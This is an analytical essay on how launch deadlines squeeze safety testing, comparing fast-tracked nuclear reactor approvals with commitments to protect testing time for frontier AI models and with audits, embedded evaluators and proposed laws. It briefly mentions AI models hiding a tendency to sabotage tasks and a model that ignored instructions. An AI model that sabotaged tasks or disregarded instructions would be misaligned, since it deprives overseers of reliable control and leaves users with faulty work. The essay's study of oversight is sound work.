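The Mark-0 could not have tested any of this. The American Nuclear Society (2026) reports that, unlike the commercial reactor Antares plans to build, the Mark-0 had no system for removing heat or generating electricity. Its test showed only that the chain reaction could run safely at almost no power, but the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely".

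### Did the goal shrink to fit the date?

The order called only for criticality, so the companies met it as written. The department also did not hide its plans. According to Exchange Monitor's report on Garrish's testimony, the demonstration reactors would not produce power, and Antares was already planning a zero-power test in January.

Aalo's plans became more modest. Nuclear Engineering International had described its test reactor as a "power-producing full-scale experimental nuclear power plant". The reactor that started on 4 July was a zero-power version, which Aalo began building in November 2025, three months after it broke ground on the full-power one. Aalo now expects to produce electricity in 2027. A laboratory report from June 2025 gave 2027 as the expected date for Aalo-X to go critical, so the deadline seems to have brought the first chain reaction forward by at least several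 months and to have had less effect on when Aalo will first produce electricity.

The department also applied the goal loosely. The order had set up the pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, but only Ward 250 was outside one. On 1 July the Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met when Unity became the third reactor to start, although Unity belonged to a successor scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The pilot programme's own third reactor, Aalo, did not start until 20 minutes into 4 July.

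Reducing the scope was a sensible way to meet a fixed date, and much safer than trying to run a new reactor at full power by July. Radiant, another company in the programme, had planned a 150-hour run at full power (Exchange Monitor's *Advanced nuclear companies confident of meeting July 4 deadline*) and was not among the four. But when the scope is reduced, a headline about four new reactors can make the technology sound more mature than it is.

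### The case for the deadline

Supporters say the programme showed that much of the usual delay is unnecessary. Huff had told NPR that research reactors typically take at least two years to build, but Aalo built its test reactor in less than eight months. Deployable Energy got its safety analysis approved in 106 days. Yasir Arafat, Aalo's president, argued that physics had never been the hardest problem and that the country "simply forgot how to build".

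Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the clean-energy group ClearPath, make a more careful case. They point out that scientists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942, and argue that the programme's value lies in what the companies learned on the way. The Breakthrough Institute similarly argues that nuclear developers have often gone straight from paper designs to commercial plants, where every mistake is expensive. A cheap prototype lets developers find some of those mistakes early. On this view, the deadline increased testing because it made companies build prototypes they might otherwise have skipped.

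This is a good argument, and the reactors do differ from GPT-4o and Crossrail. Their deadline was for the test itself, while the other two deadlines took time away from testing a finished product. But the four starts do not show that the old reviews were needlessly slow. The reactors were tiny or ran at almost no power, and Antares could use an existing laboratory building and fuel made to a specification that a military project had already developed. The projects also had the Energy Secretary's attention.

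The result also doesn't show which change saved the time. Adding reviewers and overlapping design with construction may have saved more time than shortening the rules. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired from the commission in 2025, doubted that cutting the rules would simplify reviews, because the detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the looser orders could break environmental laws that still applied.

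### Who could say no

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was the programme's most persistent critic. He told Brumfiel in *Red, white and glowing blue*, "Yes, of course, if you bend all the rules, you can do things quickly." Hanson and Huff objected more to the secrecy, which they thought would damage public trust in nuclear power.

The criticism about independence is harder to dismiss because supporters of the programme also made it. The Breakthrough Institute wrote in 2025 that officials were tentatively scheduling approvals before companies had completed their applications, and that the date put "extraordinary pressure" on reviewers to approve. It recommended planned stops, called hold points, where reviewers would judge the evidence so far, so that they would not face a single all-or-nothing decision just before 4 July.

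The Energy Secretary was responsible for meeting the President's date, and his department also decided whether each reactor was safe to start. The order gave every applicant a team of officials to speed up its application, and each member reported directly to the Secretary. The department says these teams had no authority over the safety reviewers, but both groups worked for the Secretary, whereas Berlin's building authority had nothing to gain from an airport opening on time.

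The eight projects may have been late because reviewers held some companies back, or because those companies were not ready to ask for approval. The faults that the readiness teams listed, and how each company fixed them, would be much better evidence of how strict the reviews were.

### What four safe starts can show

A reactor can be dangerous even at low power. In 1961 a worker at the same Idaho site pulled a control rod too far out of SL-1, a small Army reactor that was shut down at the time, and the surge in power killed three people. Four starts without such an accident are therefore some evidence that the companies had the chain reaction under control.

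But at 95% confidence, four safe starts rule out only an accident rate above 53% per start, using the calculation behind the rule of three. Nobody thought the risk was near that high, so the safe starts should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Zero-power tests reveal little about the consequences of a weak review. The amount of long-lived radioactive material in a core depends roughly on how much energy the core has released, and a year at 30 megawatts releases about 2.6 billion times as much energy as ten hours at 10 watts. A zero-power test would have gone just as well if the reviewers had missed a serious flaw in a cooling system. Nor would it have exposed weaknesses in the rules on security, waste and discharges, most of which matter much more once a reactor runs at power.

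Any of these designs will need an NRC licence before it can be used to sell electricity, and the NRC's review might catch what the department missed. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC has agreed to greatly restrict its further safety and security reviews of designs the department has authorised. An error made in a hurry for a test reactor could then be repeated in a commercial one.

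### Fixed licensing periods for the NRC

On the same day, Trump also signed Executive Order 14300, which called for the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025) says the NRC should pause these deadlines only for a failure by the applicant. It also says that a reasonably diligent applicant must be able to get through the process "successfully in the time allotted", which leans towards approval more than a deadline alone would.

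The NRC charges companies for its reviewers' hours, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. Unlike the FDA's review targets, a cap can take effect months before the deadline, because the NRC has to pay for every further hour itself once a review reaches it. Difficult designs are the most likely to reach the cap, and they also most need the extra hours.

Both parts are now in force. The NRC adopted the 12- and 18-month schedules, effective 23 May 2025, and set the caps in its fee rule for fiscal year 2026. It has since renewed the licence of the Robinson nuclear plant in less than 12 months, its fastest renewal review. It has sped up renewals partly by using shorter environmental assessments. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, acknowledged that these assessments do not require the public meeting and draft comment period that a full environmental statement does (Power Magazine's *How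 Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*).

The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations. The NRC usually completes three to six sets of rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. In March 2026 officials said they were on target, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the NRC had finished five of 27 planned sets, and Nieh acknowledged that some would be late but said, "We are not rushing our work." He attributed the delays to processing public comments and getting each rule through White House review. The Department of Energy rewrote its own orders faster because it did not have to seek public comment.

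## Commitments that protect testing from the calendar

The NRC's new licensing periods set a deadline for reviewers. Other commitments prohibit a launch until testing is complete, and AI developers and governments made or proposed several of these in 2025 and 2026. Such commitments are most useful when outsiders would notice a breach and the people who want to launch cannot waive them alone. The table compares the main ones already in use.

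| Commitment | What it binds | Who can set it aside | How a breach could come to light | Known delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code: 20 business days for most tests | Evaluation before a model goes on the EU market | The developer, by justifying a shorter period | The developer's report to the EU's AI Office | None disclosed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model in research on later ones | Anthropic | Usage records, if evaluators can see them | Too new to tell |
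| OpenAI's safety framework | Release and, at the highest level, development | OpenAI's leadership | System cards, staff or outside evaluators | Probably helped to hold up Astra in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Transparency, and matching rivals' safety efforts | Anthropic | Its published reports | None that Anthropic has attributed to it |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' access, not the release | The developer | The evaluators' own statements | None disclosed |

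### Twenty business days in the EU code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains the most specific commitment on testing time. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires that evaluation teams have "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations". As an example, it states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

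The code requires adequate time for testing and gives 20 days as an example, so a developer could argue that a week is enough for a familiar test on a small update. The code also doesn't set when the 20 days begin, so a developer might count days spent testing an unfinished version. It does require a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, but the developer doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies.

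Evaluators must also have "adequate access to the model", which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must have enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. METR did not have access to o3's reasoning when it tested the model.

A developer must normally use outside evaluators, who are entitled to the same conditions. It does not have to use them if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

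The developer must describe the evaluators' access and resources in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after the launch if the developer sends a shorter one at once and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The office might therefore not learn of a one-week test until the model had been in use for three weeks, and the public sees at most a summary.

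Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that steps that slow approvals could hold back AI development in Europe. Both companies were objecting to the code as a whole. xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the rest, so evidently not every critic objected to the safety rules.

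The stronger practical objection is that a test period of 20 business days is too long for the current pace of releases. OpenAI launched four GPT-6 models in under three months in 2026, a period with about 65 business days. Testing them one after another would take 80. OpenAI could test several models at once if it had enough evaluators, or claim that some updates were about as safe as their predecessors. But that exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains, which is rarely true of a new flagship model.

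### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Under its newest rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at improving later models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

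The rule gives Anthropic time to look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks, before the new model can affect its successor.

The wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research faster by a fraction *g*. During the wait, the company loses the extra 14*g* days of work that the new model would have added. Making up that work at the new speed takes 14*g*/(1 + *g*) days:

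- If the new model speeds up research by 20%, the wait costs about 2.3 days.
- If it doubles the speed, the wait costs seven days.

The cost therefore rises as models become more useful for research, and so does the temptation to drop the rule.

Fourteen days contain only ten business days, half of what the EU code treats as appropriate for most tests. As Constantin describes it, the rule sets a length of time but requires no particular result from the model. Testers get a head start, but someone still has to decide what to do if they find a problem on day 13. The rule also depends on Anthropic's own view of which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at improving the next one.

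### Release gates in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for dangerous abilities in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

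OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The people who choose the launch date can therefore overrule advice to postpone it, unless the board intervenes.

The framework also allows for a faster release schedule by relying on automated tests that OpenAI can run on every new model, with occasional deeper investigations to check that those tests still work. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but a fault that only a deeper investigation would reveal might go unnoticed through several launches.

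OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to pause at that level, but only until it had set a standard for safeguards. The framework did not contain that standard.

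OpenAI therefore seems to have settled the standard when the model that had to meet it was almost finished. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework in August. The gate probably delayed Astra, and most commitments have not delayed a release. But a company with an almost finished model has an obvious reason to choose a standard it can already meet.

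The EU code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to describe in advance, at least in outline, what safeguards each level of risk would need. They must also confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and explain any later change in a dated log. A company can still lower its standard, but regulators will see when it did so.

The code also allows a signatory to proceed with a release only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin in case tests underestimated the model. The developer still makes this judgement itself. The code recommends that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or products, which would give that person some of the independence that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority.

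Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) works in a similar way. When a model reaches a critical level of ability, the company cannot make it generally available until an internal governance body finds the argument for its safety adequate.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Of the three companies, Anthropic had made the strictest promise, which was to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment when it revised its policy in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

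Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors continued. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promises in its new policy to be transparent and to match rivals' safety efforts, but is much less constrained by its own rules. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising a report in Time, says the company also cited the lack of federal regulation.

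According to Time, Anthropic's one remaining promise was to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is easy to dispute when several companies are close together, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it holds.

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model anyway. The delay supports its claim that it can act responsibly without a fixed rule, and weakens Kaplan's argument that it is pointless for one company to stop alone. But the managers who made that decision also face the commercial pressure. They could easily decide against a delay next time, and outsiders could not accuse them of breaking a promise.

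### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have left themselves some room to respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would have to meet four conditions:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
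3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer and says the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' efforts could raise its standards or limit them, depending on what those rivals do.

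Critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The obvious worry is that one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their rules.

These clauses have a sensible rationale, since holding back a model prevents less harm if anyone can already get similar help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. That reasoning applies to misuse, and only if the two models offer similar help. It doesn't apply to a model's own misbehaviour, because a developer's agent doesn't become more reliable when a rival's agent is unreliable. It also can't justify shorter tests, because a developer has to measure its own model before it can know that the model adds nothing to the danger.

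### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has kept any of these promises. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with access like an employee's, are meant to help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to having them, and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. The evaluators had started work by the end of November.

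On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for working on site, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results.

Giving outside testers access during training saves time later. Suppose they need two weeks to build their tools and learn a new system, as in the earlier example, and the developer gives them four weeks with the final model. Testers who start preparing only then have two weeks left for testing, while those who prepared during training could use all four without delaying the launch.

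Their main weakness is that they can only warn, like the Jacobs engineers who worked inside Crossrail. They also need the developer's permission to work on site, so they may hesitate to embarrass it. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, a standard that is hard to meet for anyone who depends on access to the developer's office. Publication rights help, because a company that ignores a warning must expect others to read about it.

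Voluntary access can also lapse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year earlier, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. Neither side has said the relationship is over, but no rule required Anthropic to continue it.

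### Audits and staff who object

A launch date puts less pressure on audits, the approach in Illinois's SB 315, because the auditor does not have to finish before the launch. To check whether a deadline affected testing, an auditor would need only the dates when the developer froze each model, tests began and ended, managers approved the release, and the model launched. Those dates would settle disputes like the one over GPT-4o.

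However, audit findings come late. With annual audits and evenly spaced launches, a model would have been public for six months on average before the auditor looked at its tests. Audits are therefore better at discouraging future rushed releases than at stopping the current one.

Staff may know immediately when a test is rushed. The EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a serious risk to the authorities. These are only examples, but other EU law protects whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who assess catastrophic risks and report them, and requires those developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

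Such laws only partly fit the problem of rushed testing. A tester who had one week instead of four may have no evidence of a catastrophic danger, because that evidence might have appeared in the three weeks that were cut. A company could solve this by giving testers a formal right to record that their work is unfinished, and requiring whoever approves the launch to read that statement and answer it in writing. Thiokol's engineers had no such right on the night before the Challenger launch, and their objections never reached the officials who made the final decision.

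### Why a shared rule changes the incentive

A numerical example illustrates Kaplan's argument against stopping alone. Two hypothetical companies with equally good models each earn 10 points if both finish testing. If one launches early while the other is still testing, it takes 4 points of sales from the other. Every early launch also costs each company an average of 2 points through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust.

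| | B finishes testing | B launches early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A finishes testing** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **A launches early** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more points by launching early. The same is true for B, so both launch early and earn 6 each, although both would have preferred 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

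A shared rule can remove the advantage of launching early. Suppose a company that breaks the rule has a chance *q* of being caught and loses *F* points if it is. An early launch then loses an extra *qF* points on average, and it stops being worthwhile once *qF* is more than 2. With a penalty of 10 points, inspectors need to catch more than one breach in five. If they catch only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 40. Embedded evaluators and audits raise *q*, which makes a moderate penalty sufficient.

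The companies would gain from this rule even if they cared only about profit, which helps explain why they have asked for one.

The table also shows how a competitor clause could help. If B were certain to launch as soon as A did, A's early launch would earn it 6 points instead of 12, and A would do better to wait. For this to work, B has to respond quickly and A has to expect it. OpenAI's four conditions would slow its response, which would weaken the threat but make OpenAI less likely to drop a safeguard because of a rumour about a rival.

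Real companies differ from this example. If being first is worth only 1 point, a company's own losses from a bad launch are enough to make it wait even without the rule. OpenAI may have been in that position with GPT-6.1 Astra, which ignored instructions and would have annoyed customers. The companies also compete again at each launch, so they can reward each other's patience. A third developer outside the rule, perhaps in another country, could take sales from both. The rule would still stop A and B from racing each other, but following it would cost them more.

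### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's limits

Amodei wants Congress to write such rules, and his November essay disclosing Anthropic's delays lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the pace of the whole frontier. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, so the first check would come long before any launch date.

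Amodei also argues that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. He thinks liability is essential but not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. His larger complaint is that even the best practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are "woefully inadequate" for the risks ahead.

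Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore gives no values for *q* or *F* in the payoff table.

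A speed limit that allowed one large step in ability every six months would make the end of each period a date to aim for, and companies might be ready to launch that day whether or not their tests were complete. A limit that lifts only on proof of safeguards creates no such date, but it does require a good way to measure ability.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next fragment of text an average probability of 1 in 8, using a geometric mean, its perplexity is 8. A lower score means better predictions. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company near the limit could then keep improving its models in ways perplexity did not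 capture.

The companies may not be able to agree on such limits by themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to adopt measures that change developers' incentives.

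### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

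| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on a launch date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A launch goes ahead unless the regulator blocks it |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A launch waits for the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on the growth of abilities | Evaluators could see a shortened test as it happened |

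Requiring approval in advance protects testing most directly, because the developer can't launch until someone outside the company is satisfied. Berlin's building authority had this power. A regulator that can only block a launch has to notice a problem and act beforehand, which is harder if the company has shortened the tests that would have revealed it.

The SAFE AI draft would do the most to raise the chance of detecting a breach. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and several new generations of models could appear in that time.

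### A release schedule that starts with the tests

A company can protect its testing time without waiting for Congress. For example, a developer that plans 12 weeks of training could first set the length of its tests at four weeks, based on the 20 business days in the EU code. It could then allow two weeks for repairs and repeat tests, one week for the release decision and the safety report, and one week between the announcement and the launch.

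The four weeks begin when the developer freezes the model's weights. If training runs late, testing starts later and still lasts four weeks.

Next, the developer needs a schedule reserve. Suppose its last five models reached this point 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 weeks late. A four-week reserve would have covered four of the five. This is a simple form of reference class forecasting. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but they are better evidence of the likely delay than the plan is.

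| Step | Length | Finished if training is on time | Finished if training is 4 weeks late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, up to the freeze | 12 weeks | Week 12 | Week 16 |
| Tests of the frozen model | 4 weeks | Week 16 | Week 20 |
| Repairs and repeat tests | 2 weeks | Week 18 | Week 22 |
| Release decision and safety report | 1 week | Week 19 | Week 23 |
| Announcement, then launch | 1 week | Week 20 | Week 24 |

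The company plans its staff and computing around a launch in week 24 but announces no date until the model has passed the release gate. It can give customers who need to plan ahead a range of dates, as the British review recommended after Crossrail. If training is seven weeks late, the launch moves to week 27 and the tests still last four weeks.

By contrast, a developer that announced a week 20 release at the start and finishes training four weeks late has four weeks left for eight weeks of work. Even if it writes the report during the tests and announces nothing further, it has to choose between testing and repairs.

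The two weeks for repairs are enough to add a filter or restrict a feature, then repeat the affected tests. If fixing a serious fault requires more training, the developer has to freeze the model again and test it for another four weeks. If the extra training takes two weeks and the second round of tests finds no problems, a launch planned for week 24 would move to week 28.

That restart gives the team a reason to avoid retraining, or to call a large change a small one. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should therefore decide which changes trigger a restart, much as NASA's technical authority was meant to decide what counted as an anomaly.

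The schedule has drawbacks. If training finishes on time, the company may have computing capacity with no customers for up to four weeks, though it can use some of it for research. The sales team gets one week's notice. Competitors that announce dates early may attract customers who don't want to wait for an unnamed product.

### When a rival launches in week 18

Suppose training was four weeks late, the tests are half finished, and a rival unexpectedly launches a comparable model in week 18. Launching the same day would bring the release forward by six weeks but remove two weeks of tests and all the time for repairs.

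If the developer planned 1,000 trials at a steady rate, it has run 500. Even if all 500 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 clean trials. Outside testers who needed two weeks to set up would have no results.

The developer has some ways to respond without shortening the tests:

- It can skip the week between announcement and launch, and release the model in week 23.
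- It can release an earlier version that has already passed its tests, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o if something went wrong.
- It can lower the price of its current model, or announce that a new one is in testing without giving a date.

These measures recover only part of what the rival's launch costs the company, so the schedule will hold only if the company has decided in advance who can change it and that person can accept some lost sales. Before any rival appears, the company can also write down its reasons for the four weeks. This should help because a manager who wants to shorten that period then has to explain which reason no longer applies. A rival's launch makes waiting more expensive but provides no new evidence about whether the developer's own model is safe.

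If both companies had to complete the same test period, the rival's launch would be much less surprising. The rival would have frozen its model at least four weeks before launch, and embedded evaluators would have known.

### Would a government review become another deadline?

If a law requires approval before release, companies will want to know how long approval can take. If Congress gave the regulator a maximum of 30 days, approvals could bunch just before the deadline, as they have at the FDA. The EU's 20 business days are closer to a minimum for the tester. A minimum gives nobody a reason to hurry, but developers may come to treat it as the normal length and stop testing then even when a model needs more.

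The most important rule would be what happens if the 30 days end without a decision. If the model could launch automatically, the regulator would have to find proof of danger within that time, and a model with inconclusive test results would be released. If the model had to wait for approval, inconclusive results would hold it back, but the company would lose sales because of the regulator's delay and would press politicians to speed up the review.

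Companies also tend to launch at about the same time. A regulator with enough staff to review two models at once, for 30 days each, could handle 24 a year. If five developers applied on the same day, it would have 60 days of team time over the next 30 days, or 12 for each model. To handle such a rush, the regulator would need more staff than its average workload required, or permission to take longer when several applications arrived together.

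The redesigned drug reviews suggest some improvements. The review clock could start only when the developer had frozen the model and submitted complete results, and stop if the model changed. Reviewers could report problems halfway through and be allowed one extension that did not count as a missed target. Evaluators already working inside the company could do much of their work before the clock started.

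None of this would stop a developer from announcing a launch date set 30 days after its application date. A rule against announcing a date before approval would prevent that, though it would make planning harder for some customers. The regulator could also publish the date it approved each model, along with any safety problems found later, so that researchers could check for the pattern they found in drugs.
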